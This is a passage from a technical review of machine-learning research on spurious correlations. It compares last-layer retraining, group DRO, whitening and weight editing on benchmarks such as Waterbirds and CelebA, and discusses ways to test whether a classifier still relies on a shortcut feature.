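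Hill and colleagues then returned to the benchmarks' natural group shares and tried each class-balancing method in each stage. Without class balancing, the refit was either worse than standard training or within one standard deviation of it on all four benchmarks. With class balancing, the refit could make up for a badly balanced first stage. Upweighting gave a very poor network on CelebA, but a class-balanced refit of its last layer matched the best class-balanced training method, subsetting. The collapse during long upsampled runs therefore seems to leave the features largely usable.

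This accounts for most of the gain from class-balanced refitting. The 2023 experiments used upsampling in the first stage, and on CivilComments the upsampled network scored 3.6 points below one with no balancing, so refitting had a lot of room to improve it. The 92.6% that class-balanced refitting reached on Waterbirds has a simpler explanation, since those refits used half of the validation set, where the backgrounds are already balanced.

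A few combinations still beat every standard model by at least one standard deviation, including a CelebA network trained on a subset and refit with upweighting. Hill and colleagues think the particular held-out examples may matter in these cases.

### Automatic feature reweighting as hidden balancing

Automatic feature reweighting, from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, refits the last layer on a random 20% of the training data without any group labels. Each held-out example i gets a weight proportional to

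(1 / n_y) × exp(−γ p_i)

where n_y is the number of held-out examples in its class, p_i is the probability that the first model gave to its correct label, and γ is a number to tune. With γ = 0 this is plain class upweighting. With γ = 4.4, an example whose correct label got a probability of 5% weighs about 52 times as much as a classmate at 95%. The first model does badly on rare groups, so most of the extra weight goes to them. A penalty for moving far from the old last layer limits the change.

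On Waterbirds, γ = 4.4 gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, although their shares of the raw data range from 1% to 73%. Hill and colleagues therefore interpret the method as implicit group balancing, much as Qiu and colleagues had described it as constructing an approximately group-balanced dataset. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA.

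In runs with fixed settings, γ = 1 gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on CelebA, where the standard model has 47.2%, but only 72.3% on Waterbirds, no better than the standard model. Most of the CelebA gain thus needs little more than class weights. The rest is hard to get because the first model is also weak on blond women, who outnumber blond men 16 to 1 and so receive much of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find group-balancing weights from only the first model's predictions and the labels, but it failed on CelebA. With true group-balanced weights, the refit reached 86%.

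Selective last-layer fine-tuning, also from the 2023 paper by LaBonte and colleagues, is harder to fit into this account. It adjusts the existing last layer, instead of fitting a new one, on at most 500 held-out examples where the final network and an earlier checkpoint disagree. On CelebA it reached 83.9% worst-group accuracy, although only 2% of the chosen examples were blond men. Random examples gave 80.2%, against 73.7% for a class-balanced refit on the whole held-out set. The random result varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and tuning on group-labelled validation data may have selected a well-placed threshold. Still, better group balance can't explain why random examples did so well.

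### Whether balance changes the offset or the weights

Hill and colleagues make a good case that balance explains most of the gain from these refits. The effect on the last layer depends on whether the classes or the groups are balanced. Class balancing only adds a constant to the ideal logit, as in the Bayes' rule correction, so a last layer that can represent the true probabilities would change only its offset b. The rise from 41.9% to 73.7% on CelebA could therefore come entirely from a threshold shift. The average accuracies on CivilComments fit this explanation, since moving a threshold can lower average accuracy, and the class-balanced refit scored 87.1% on average compared with 92.0% for the standard model.

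Changing the group ratio has a different effect. Suppose the classes are equal in size, the ratio r is the same in both, and the rarer groups are the ones where the attribute points to the wrong label. The attribute then agrees with the label 1/r times as often as it conflicts, so it should shift the ideal logit by ln(1/r) towards the label it usually goes with. The shift is 3.0 at a ratio of 0.05 and zero at a ratio of 1. The best offset is zero at every ratio, because the two classes mirror each other. In this idealised case, a refit on better-balanced data improves the worst group entirely by reducing the weight on the spurious feature. The Waterbirds and CivilComments runs come closest to this case, and they are the best sign in these experiments that refitting can do more than move a threshold.

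Real classes aren't exact mirror images of each other, and the weights of a last layer fitted to a few hundred examples can change even when only the class shares differ. None of these experiments measured the offset and the weights separately, or compared each refit with a class-scaled version of the network it started from. Hill and colleagues list as an open question how a better-balanced refit reweights the core and spurious features. Until someone measures that, a higher worst-group accuracy after balancing doesn't show that the method corrected a shortcut.

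## Refitting the last layer on group-balanced data

Deep feature reweighting, the method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, refits the last layer on held-out data that contain every group equally. The attribute is not correlated with the label in these data, so relying on it does little to help the last layer fit them. The refit can move the threshold and also change the direction of the last layer, meaning the relative weights it puts on the features. Only a change of direction can make the logit respond less to the attribute, so it matters how much of the gain comes from each change.

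### How deep feature reweighting works

Kirichenko and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way, with no weights for classes or groups.
2. Discard its last layer, compute the features of the validation examples, and rescale each feature to mean zero and unit variance.
3. Draw a random subset of the validation set in which every group is as large as the smallest one.
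4. Fit a logistic regression from features to labels on that subset, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty), which sets many weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. It is chosen by fitting the last layer on one half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. The last layer is then refit on the whole validation set.

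The smallest validation group has 133 images on Waterbirds and 182 on CelebA, so each fit uses a balanced subset of only 532 or 728 images to set 2,048 weights. Many last layers would fit so few images perfectly, which is why the penalty and the averaging matter. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy drops from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. A single fit on CelebA reaches about 85%, and the average of three reaches 88.6%.

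Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent.

| Benchmark | Standard | Standard, refit | Group DRO | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 109% |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 99% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 75% |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 101% |

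Unlike group DRO, the refit needs group labels only on the validation set, but it also trains on that set.

MultiNLI is the most informative row on thresholds. Its classes are equally common, so the refit's gain of nearly nine points can't come from correcting a skewed class prior.

### Why the refit needs new data

Refitting on a balanced subset of the training set works less well. Kirichenko and colleagues also took a network trained without the rare groups and refitted its last layer on training data that included them. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

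| Groups in the network's training data | Data for the refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | No refit | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| All | Training set | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| All | Validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Common only | No refit | 31.9 | 21.7 | 66.0 | 8.4 |
| Common only | Training set | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

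Their explanation is that a network fits the rare examples it trains on, so the features of those examples differ from those of new examples from the same group, and a layer refitted on them learns the wrong distribution. In their plots of Waterbirds features, the rare groups' training examples lay apart from their test examples. When the network had not seen the refit data, the refit and test examples coincided. This also explains why the last row beats the second one on every benchmark except Waterbirds, where the two are about level. On CelebA, the network trained without any blond men gave better features for recognising them than the network that had memorised 1,387 of them.

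So standard training leaves the core feature readable even when worst-group accuracy is very low. In another Waterbirds experiment, a standard network scored 73.8% on its worst group with ordinary test images. It scored 93.7% when the same birds appeared on plain grey backgrounds, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

Waterbirds is a weak test of what a network learns from training on the benchmark, though. A network pretrained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) reaches 88.7% worst-group accuracy with no training on Waterbirds beyond refitting the last layer. The same procedure reaches only 73.1% on CelebA.

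Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logit for a full Waterbirds image is roughly the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. The two-feature model assumes this form, with αy for the bird and βa for the background.

### The two-feature example after a refit

To see what the refit does, suppose the frozen features are two numbers:

c = y + noise (the core feature)

s = a + noise (the spurious feature)

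The noises are independent and normal, with variance σ² = 0.25. The classes are equally common, and a agrees with y in 95% of the training examples, which makes the correlation between them ρ = 0.9. The last layer computes z = w_c · c + w_s · s + b. Fitting it to the labels by least squares keeps the algebra short and gives b = 0 and

w_c = (1 + σ² − ρ²) / D

w_s = ρσ² / D

where D = (1 + σ²)² − ρ². The spurious weight is positive because c is noisy and s offers a second opinion that is usually right. On data with equal groups, ρ is zero and s says nothing about the label, so w_s is zero too.

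| | Standard fit | Refit on equal groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core weight w_c | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Spurious weight w_s | 0.30 | 0 |
| Change in logit when a flips | 0.60 | 0 |
| Accuracy where a agrees with y | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy where a conflicts with y | 80.8% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy of reading a from s | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The last row stays the same because the refit doesn't change the features. A probe would predict the attribute equally well before and after the refit, but the model's output no longer depends on it.

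Changing the offset could not have produced this gain, because the two conflicting groups are tied at 80.8% and moving the threshold in either direction makes one of them worse. The best single offset would recover none of the gain, while the refit would recover all of it. With unequal classes, as on CelebA, there would also be an offset to remove, and a refit on equal groups would change the offset and the feature weights at once.

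The spurious weight reaches zero only under the assumptions of the example. A refit on a few hundred examples leaves some random weight on s. The noise in the two features may also be correlated, for instance because bright photographs raise both. The best layer on equal groups then uses s to cancel part of the noise in c. With a noise correlation of 0.5, w_s is −0.08 on equal groups, against 0.20 for a standard fit to the same features, so flipping the attribute moves the logit about 40% as far, in the opposite direction. Because the refit minimises errors on balanced data, it usually reduces the response to the attribute but may not remove it. On medical images, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that refitted models can remain susceptible to the shortcut even when worst-group accuracy improves.

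Kirichenko and colleagues partly reduced a model's reliance on backgrounds in a nine-class version of ImageNet by refitting its last layer on images with randomly swapped backgrounds. Changing a test image's background then left the prediction the same 92.4% of the time, compared with 87.5% when they refitted the layer on ordinary images.

### Are group DRO's features any better?

If refitting the last layer on features from standard training matches group DRO, then perhaps group DRO never learned better features. To test this, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained networks with standard training, class reweighting, group reweighting and group DRO, then refit each network's last layer using deep feature reweighting. Only an advantage in the features should remain after the refit.

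They tuned group DRO for worst-group accuracy and stopped its training at the best checkpoint, but did not tune standard training in this way, so the comparison before the refit favours group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy from their detailed results, which average three runs for Waterbirds and CelebA.

| Benchmark | Standard | Standard, refit | Group DRO | Group DRO, refit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
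| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |
| FMoW | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 |

Before the refit, group DRO leads standard training in worst-group accuracy by 47 points on CelebA and 22 on Waterbirds. Afterwards the two are less than two points apart on every benchmark, and standard training is ahead on two of them. Izmailov and colleagues also refitted many group DRO runs with different settings. The best runs gained nothing, so their last layers were already close to optimal for their features. Runs trained for too long had poor worst-group accuracy, and the refit recovered most of the loss. Long training therefore seems to put more weight on the spurious features without destroying the core ones.

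They conclude that robust methods do well "because they improve the last linear layer, not the underlying feature representations". The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that a linear layer can extract the label about equally well from either set of features. It doesn't show where group DRO made its change. Group DRO trains every layer, and in the two-feature example halving s inside the network has the same effect on the logit as halving w_s in the last layer. Refitting the last layer would hide which of the two happened. This hardly matters for choosing a method, since refitting takes less compute and reaches the same accuracy.

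Three benchmarks complicate the picture:

- **CivilComments.** The refit made group DRO three points worse, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that the refit doesn't always find the best linear layer. A small difference after a refit may therefore reflect the refit and not the features.
- **FMoW.** The aim there is to do well on rare regions, with no shortcut to remove. The refit added about ten points to both methods, far more than group DRO's own gain of under two. The validation images used for the refit are also more recent than the training images, like the test images, so some of the gain could come from adapting to newer photographs.
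- **Chest X-rays.** The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut is the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. No healthy patient in the data has a drain, so equal groups are impossible, and they refitted on all the validation data. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. It rose only from 68.8% to 71.6%, but none of that rise can be due to the offset, because moving a threshold doesn't change a ranking.

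The choice of network mattered more than the choice of training method. With ConvNeXt Large, a larger and more recent network, standard training followed by a refit reached worst-group accuracies of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Across 78 networks on each benchmark, worst-group accuracy after the refit rose almost linearly with ordinary average accuracy. How well the features encoded the attribute was a poor predictor by comparison. On MultiNLI, one change in regularisation raised worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 90.1% for predicting negation from the features, but only from 73.8% to 74.6% for the task itself.

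### How much of the gain is offset

These results don't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the direction, because the refit changes both. Kirichenko and colleagues' closest experiment to an offset-only refit uses learnable weight scaling, a method from research on rare classes. It keeps the old last layer and learns one multiplier per class for its weights, using class-balanced samples of the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 40.0% on Waterbirds and 35.6% on CelebA, lower than with no adjustment. They attribute this to the method having too few parameters, one per class, to remove the reliance on spurious features.

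That explanation is incomplete, because Seo and Han also used one number per class and reached 82.8% on CelebA. They added a constant to each logit and maximised worst-group accuracy directly, whereas the low-scoring experiment multiplied each logit and minimised a class-balanced loss. It also chose its multipliers on data the network had already fitted. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence about how much a well-chosen offset can help.

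Comparing two experiments gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from adjusting the classes alone. Wei and colleagues changed only a class factor, while Izmailov and colleagues refitted the whole last layer. Their standard ResNet-50 models started with similar worst-group accuracy, at 70.7% and 68.9% respectively on Waterbirds and 44.9% and 44.0% on CelebA.

| Benchmark | Gain from one factor | Gain from the refit | Ratio |
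| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 6.5 points | 22.2 points | 29% |
| CelebA | 34.6 points | 45.4 points | 76% |

By this estimate, the offset accounts for about three quarters of the refit's gain on CelebA and under a third on Waterbirds. As with group DRO, the percentages exaggerate the difference between the benchmarks. If the accuracies are converted to distances from the threshold, as in the two-feature model, the gain left for the change of direction is 0.60 units of logit noise on Waterbirds and 0.43 on CelebA. The refit probably improves the direction by a similar amount on both, but CelebA has a much larger offset to remove.

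Two other results suggest that the direction does change. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues' refit has higher worst-group accuracy (88.3% against 79.4%) and higher average accuracy (91.3% against 90.7%) than Wei and colleagues' scaled model, so it is unlikely to be another point on the same trade-off curve. On Waterbirds, Wei and colleagues' group-balanced refit ended 15 points above their scaled standard model, and class scaling could not improve the refit further.

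These comparisons come from different laboratories and codebases. A cleaner test would be to take one network and one balanced held-out set, fit b with w fixed, then fit w and b together, and report both worst-group accuracies.

### Whitening the features first

A refit can also change the layer's direction without group labels. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) starts from the usual penalty on the squared weights of a logistic regression. A feature that varies little needs a large weight to affect the logit, and the penalty discourages large weights. The fitted layer therefore relies more on features that vary a lot, whether or not they are the right ones. If the background accounts for more of the variation in the features than the bird does, the layer tends to rely on the background.

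Whitening transforms the features so that they have unit variance and no correlation with one another. In whitened coordinates the ordinary penalty is

τ × (sum over directions j of v_j² / λ_j)

where v_j is the weight on direction j, λ_j is the original variance in that direction, and τ is the strength of the penalty. Fitting on whitened features drops the division by λ_j, so every direction costs the same.

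Their theory uses two features like c and s above, with the spurious one stretched by a factor γ, plus many noise features. With equal classes and more noise features than examples, the weights fitted after whitening approach the formulas for w_c and w_s from the worked example, except that w_s is also divided by γ. This division cancels the stretching, so the spurious feature no longer gains from being large, but it still gains from its correlation ρ with the label unless the groups are balanced. In their simulation the noise in both features is tiny (σ² = 0.01) and ρ is 0.8, so the spurious term gets a weight of 0.02 against 0.97 for the core. In the noisier worked example the formulas give 0.30 against 0.58.

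Holstege and colleagues fitted probes to the training features of standard networks, with the classes weighted equally. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points compared with no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points compared with rescaling each feature separately. It also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. For MultiNLI, they suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature and that the task may need them.

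Most of the Waterbirds gain probably comes from a change in the direction of the weights. The probes without whitening were class-balanced too, so whitening didn't add a prior correction. The mean of the group accuracies also rose significantly, whereas moving the threshold in Seo and Han's Waterbirds runs barely changed it. Their measure of simplicity, the variance of the logit divided by the squared length of the weights, also fell sharply, and it doesn't depend on the offset.

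Adding whitening to deep feature reweighting helped on Waterbirds and made no significant difference on the other two benchmarks. The Waterbirds split in these experiments has 13 validation images in its smallest group, compared with 133 in the usual split, so each balanced fit had at most 52 images. Whitening may be more useful with so few images than with the usual amount of data.

### Editing one weight

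Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change even less of the last layer. They copy the network and train a new last layer on the copy to predict the spurious attribute, such as gender. The copy shows which feature matters most for the attribute, using a score that combines activations and gradients. They then go back to the original network and edit the weight on that feature, one weight per class. With w as the class's weight vector and w_j as the selected weight, the full edit replaces w_j by

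−(‖w‖² − w_j² + 1) / w_j

which makes the new decision plane perpendicular to the old one. In practice they move only part of the way, by a fraction r.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA. The paper describes the method as free of group annotations, but it needs attribute labels. Choosing r by worst-group accuracy also requires group labels. For CelebA, the paper used gender labels on 202,599 images, the size of the training, validation and test sets combined.

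Editing a last-layer weight changes the classifier's direction and also moves its threshold. Changing w_j by Δ adds Δ · φ_j(x) to the logit. In a ResNet-50, the features are averages of non-negative numbers, so the edit shifts the logit in the same direction for every input. The average shift acts like an offset, and only the variation around it changes how the model responds to different inputs.

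The Waterbirds result is far higher than the 82% that Seo and Han reached with a threshold or the 77% that Wei and colleagues did, so the direction must have changed. The CelebA result is harder to interpret, because much of the gain could be a threshold shift that came with the refit. Average accuracy fell from 95.9% to 90.3%, close to the 90.7% that Wei and colleagues got by scaling alone, and worst-group accuracy was within about five points of theirs.

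### Choosing the loss weights

Discarding examples to balance a held-out set is wasteful when the set is small, and weighting the loss keeps all of them. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how large the weights should be when a refit has a limited amount of data. They study two classes, without groups, with normally distributed features and a squared loss. Let π be the share of the rare class, R the ratio of the common class to the rare one, and δ the number of features divided by the number of refit examples. The weight on the rare class that gives both classes equal error is

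R + (R − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

With unlimited data, δ is zero and the formula reduces to the usual ratio of class sizes. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the right weight is 7, while the usual ratio gives 4. The fitted offset b is exactly zero at the right weight. In this model, refitting with the usual ratio therefore leaves an offset against the rare class, which a later threshold change could remove.

They tested this on hair texture in CelebA, where 21% of people have straight hair. Most of the 512 features in their network barely varied, so they counted only the 3 directions that explain 99% of the variation. For a refit on 20 images, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3, while the ratio of class sizes gives 3.8. The larger weight had a much lower error on the worse class.

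If δ is larger than 2π, no weight makes the two errors equal. This might help explain a result that seems to contradict their theory, in which weighting beats discarding data. Kirichenko and colleagues refit the last layer on the CelebA validation set. Worst-group accuracy was 67.7% when they sampled the groups equally often, which on average has the same effect as weighting, and 88.3% when they used a subset with equal numbers from each group. Blond men are 0.9% of the validation set, so 2π is 0.018 if they are treated as the rare class, while δ is 0.10 if all 2,048 features count. With only a handful of effective features, however, δ would be well below 2π, and the two refits also differed in their penalty and training procedure.

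A correction for group shares inside the loss, like the one that *Project-Probe-Aggregate* applied to CLIP features, is another way to keep all the data. The two-feature example shows why worst-group accuracy tended to peak near the theoretical strength of that correction. Suppose the classes are equal and the attribute agrees with the label 95% of the time. If training adds the log share of each group to the logits, multiplied by a strength t, the probe has to learn only what the added term leaves out:

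logit of the probe = core part + (1 − t) × 2.94a

where 2.94 is ln(0.95 / 0.05). At t = 0 this is a standard probe. At t = 1 the attribute drops out, as in a refit on equal groups, and at t = 2 the probe responds to the attribute as strongly as the standard one did, in the wrong direction. The best offset stays at zero throughout, because the two classes mirror each other.

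## Tests of whether the shortcut is still used

In the two-feature model, a badly placed threshold can produce a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy even when the classifier doesn't use the shortcut. With α = 2, the CelebA-like offset b = −1.5 and no weight on the spurious attribute (β = 0), average accuracy is 95.4% and worst-group accuracy is 69.1%. Yet *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) calls worst-group accuracy the standard metric for whether models use spurious correlations, and treats a large gap as a strong sign that they do. Similarly, refitting the last layer on balanced data usually raises worst-group accuracy, and this is usually taken to mean that the model has stopped using the shortcut.

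### A refitted skin-cancer classifier

Le and colleagues tested refitting on 20,394 photographs of skin lesions, of which 2,513 were malignant. Nearly half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. To fill the missing group, they pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets. They trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way, then applied deep feature reweighting using a validation set with 60 images from each group. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

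| Group | Standard | Refit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Average | 90.1 | 87.4 |

The paper reports that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst under the standard model. After the refit, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%, so the minimum over groups rose by 13 points, not 21.

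A threshold change might have done better than the refit. If accuracies are converted to distances from the threshold, as in the two-feature model, the two groups without patches are 0.37 and 1.58 units away in the standard model and 1.07 and 0.76 in the refitted one. Moving the threshold increases one class's distance and reduces the other's by the same amount, so the total stays the same. The total was 1.95 before the refit and 1.84 after it, so the refit did not improve the separation of malignant from benign lesions without patches. Splitting the original 1.95 evenly would give both groups about 83.5% accuracy, and patched malignant lesions about 84%. These estimates assume normal noise of equal width in every group, but they are well above the refitted model's 77.7%.

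On Waterbirds, the same procedure did more than move a threshold. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6% for waterbirds on land and from 86.5% to 91.3% for landbirds on water. These groups belong to opposite classes, so a threshold change alone could not have raised both.

Le and colleagues then looked for signs that the refitted skin model still used the patches. The refit had set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds, so it discarded most of the features. For three benign lesions with patches, they drew class activation maps, which highlight the regions of an image that contribute to a class score. In one, the highlighted region moved from the patch to the lesion. In the other two, the lesion became more prominent but the patch still contributed.

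Le and colleagues found a likely cause in individual neurons of the final feature layer. Some respond only to patches, and the refit had dropped these. Others respond only to the lesion. A third kind responds to the lesion when there is no patch but to the patch when there is one, and the refit had kept some of these. They caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not carry over to other datasets. The maps also don't measure how much a patch changes the output.

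The accuracies in the table provide one test of whether the shortcut is still used. The image counts add up only if the 479 patched malignant test images are copies of the 479 unpatched ones. If they are, adding the patch raised the standard model's accuracy on these lesions from 64.4% to 65.0%, and the refitted model's from 85.8% to 98.6%. At least 12.8% of the refitted model's decisions on them therefore changed to "malignant" when the patch was added.

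The refit data probably explain this odd direction. Every malignant patch in them was pasted and every benign patch was real, so any visible trace of the pasting would identify a malignant lesion perfectly. The refit may therefore have introduced a new shortcut, even though the groups were nominally balanced.

### When refitting leaves the shortcut in place

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace mixed features to a standard step in image networks, the averaging of each feature over all positions in the image before the last layer. If a feature responds to the bird in one place and the water in another, averaging combines both responses into one number, and the last layer can only keep or drop them together.

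They measured the effect on images made by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph. The photograph determines the label and the digit is the shortcut. They replaced one half of an image with the same half of another image, recorded how much the output changed, and computed

core effect percentage = 100 × core effect / (core effect + spurious effect)

averaged over images. The percentage was 69.9 for the standard model, 81.6 after a refit and 95.6 for a model trained on data without the shortcut. In rough terms, swapping the digit had 43% as much effect as swapping the photograph before the refit and 23% afterwards, compared with about 5% in the clean model.

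Chew and Wang then replaced the averaging with a small attention module that learns how much weight to give each position, and refitted it together with the last layer. This brought the percentage to 95.2. Accuracy on the groups where the digit misleads was 67.5% for the standard model, 75.6% after the ordinary refit and 79.0% with the attention module. The module removed most of the remaining reliance but added only 3.4 points of accuracy over the ordinary refit. It did no better than the ordinary refit when the shortcut was the digit's own colour, since the two signals occupy the same positions.

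Useful information may also be lost before it reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes in their later layers. They refitted a classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Refits can also fail for lack of fresh data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, gave each correction method only 800 training images on most datasets, with eight in each rare group. For the refit they reused 32 of these images, eight per group. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely moved. On a CelebA variant, worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2% to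 35.8%. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the refit had 93 images per group and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%.

### Five models and four measurements

The rows below use the two-feature model with CelebA's class shares to show what different tests can detect. "Conflict ranking" is the probability that a positive example scores higher than a negative one when both have a misleading attribute, such as a blond man and a non-blond woman.

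| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Conflict ranking | Logit change when the attribute flips | Decisions that flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard: α = 2, β = 1, b = −1.5 | 30.9% | 92.1% | 2 | 9.9% |
| Threshold moved: b = 0 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 2 | 15.7% |
| Threshold moved, stronger core: α = 2.5, b = 0 | 93.3% | 98.3% | 2 | 6.7% |
| Spurious weight removed: β = 0, b = −1.5 | 69.1% | 99.8% | 0 | 0% |
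| Both repairs: β = 0, b = 0 | 97.7% | 99.8% | 0 | 0% |

The model that ignores the attribute but has a bad threshold gets lower worst-group accuracy (69.1%) than one that uses the attribute as much as ever but has a good threshold (84.1%).

### Ranking measures

A ranking measure compares scores with each other and never with a threshold. For the conflict ranking, the two logits are

positive example: α − β + b + ε

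negative example: −α + β + b + ε′

The difference between the two scores is 2(α − β) + ε − ε′. The offset cancels, and ε − ε′ has standard deviation √2 because the two noises are independent standard normals, so the positive example ranks higher with probability Φ(√2(α − β)). A method that raises worst-group accuracy but leaves this probability at 92.1% has only moved the threshold.

Whether a ranking test detects the shortcut depends on which pairs it compares. Two examples with the same attribute value, such as a blond man and a non-blond man, rank correctly with probability Φ(√2α) (99.8%), however large β is. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability of correct ranking averaged over all positive–negative pairs. On a test set with four equal groups, half of these pairs share an attribute value, and in another quarter the attributes help the ranking. In the standard model above,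 the AUC is 97.9%, against 99.8% without the shortcut, so a large reliance on the shortcut lowers the AUC by less than two points.

A better conflict ranking can also come from a stronger core feature, as the third row of the table shows. Reporting the ranking within one attribute value next to the conflict ranking would separate the two, since one depends on α and the other on α − β. (Robust coverage, the summary of a whole scaling curve, ignores the offset too, but it also mixes α and β.)

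*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used AUC to compare ways of grouping the training data. The study used versions of four image and text datasets in which an attribute agreed with the label in 87.5% of training examples and was unrelated to it in the test set. Standard models lost 0.10 to 0.25 in AUC between the two settings. The choice of threshold can't account for any of that loss, because AUC doesn't depend on it.

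Group DRO and resampling raised AUC, in some cases by more than 0.07, when the groups combined label and attribute, so these groupings improved the ranking. Grouping by label alone tended to do worse than standard training, but the two classes were equally common from the start, so the experiment doesn't show what class balancing does on skewed data. Grouping by a second attribute, which had a visible accuracy gap but no direct link to the label, hurt in 10 of 16 experiments.

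Balanced accuracy only partly substitutes for a ranking measure, because it still depends on the threshold. In the table's standard model, moving the threshold raises balanced accuracy for men from 65% to 92%. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measuring by balanced accuracy cut the threshold optimiser's apparent loss for the whole population from 13.3 points to 5.7, much as it had for the worst group.

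In the audit, the hardest-hit group lost 5.6 points more balanced accuracy than the population did under the threshold optimiser. The same calculation on two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed gave 6.2 points, so the apparent harm to this group was within the variation between seeds.

### Changing only the attribute

The most direct test of whether a model relies on the shortcut is to change only the spurious attribute in an input and compare the outputs. As the worked example showed, moving the threshold changes how many decisions flip but does not affect how much the logit changes.

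Changes in predicted probability also depend on the offset. Increasing a logit by 2 raises the probability from 5% to 27% if the logit starts at −3, but from 27% to 73% if it starts at −1. Changes in logits depend on scale, since doubling all the logits doubles every change without altering any decision. Dividing by the spread of the logits within a group corrects for this. Comparing with the effect of the core feature, as Chew and Wang do, also corrects for it, but their percentage can rise because the core effect grows while the spurious effect stays the same.

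*UNMASK* applies the test to text. After screening on unedited examples, one language model rewrites each text to remove the cue, a program checks that the cue is gone, and another language model checks that the meaning is unchanged. The test then averages the paired change in the probability of the label that usually goes with the cue. A cue counts as used only if removing it lowers that probability significantly and by more than a set minimum.

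On MultiNLI, the test found that a BERT model used 9 of 10 candidate cues and a RoBERTa model trained on the same data used 6. RoBERTa did not respond to some cues for contradiction that BERT used. On a sentiment task, the test found no cue in use, although the candidates had passed the statistical filter for correlation with the label. A correlation in the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model uses it. Because the test measures a probability, it can't fairly compare a model before and after a threshold change, but repeating it with log-odds would solve that.

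The test requires an edit that changes only the attribute. Swapping one digit for another does this, but pasting patches onto the skin lesions may have left other traces. Gender in CelebA is harder still to edit, because it involves face shape, facial hair, makeup and hairstyle, and changing the hairstyle could easily alter the hair colour that defines the label. The mean change in the logits can also hide a response, because it is zero if the attribute raises some logits and lowers others by the same amount. The mean absolute change is therefore worth reporting as well.

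### Probing the features

A probe tests whether the features encode the attribute, but a model can encode the attribute without using it in its decisions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen. It studies a two-layer network trained on data whose label depends on whether two inputs differ in sign. A third input matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples.

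The network learns the third input, the shortcut, first because it is simpler. Once the shortcut classifies the common examples confidently, they contribute little to the loss, and the core feature stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when λ is very small, accuracy on the exceptions goes to zero as the number of inputs grows, even if there is enough data to learn the core feature in the absence of the shortcut.

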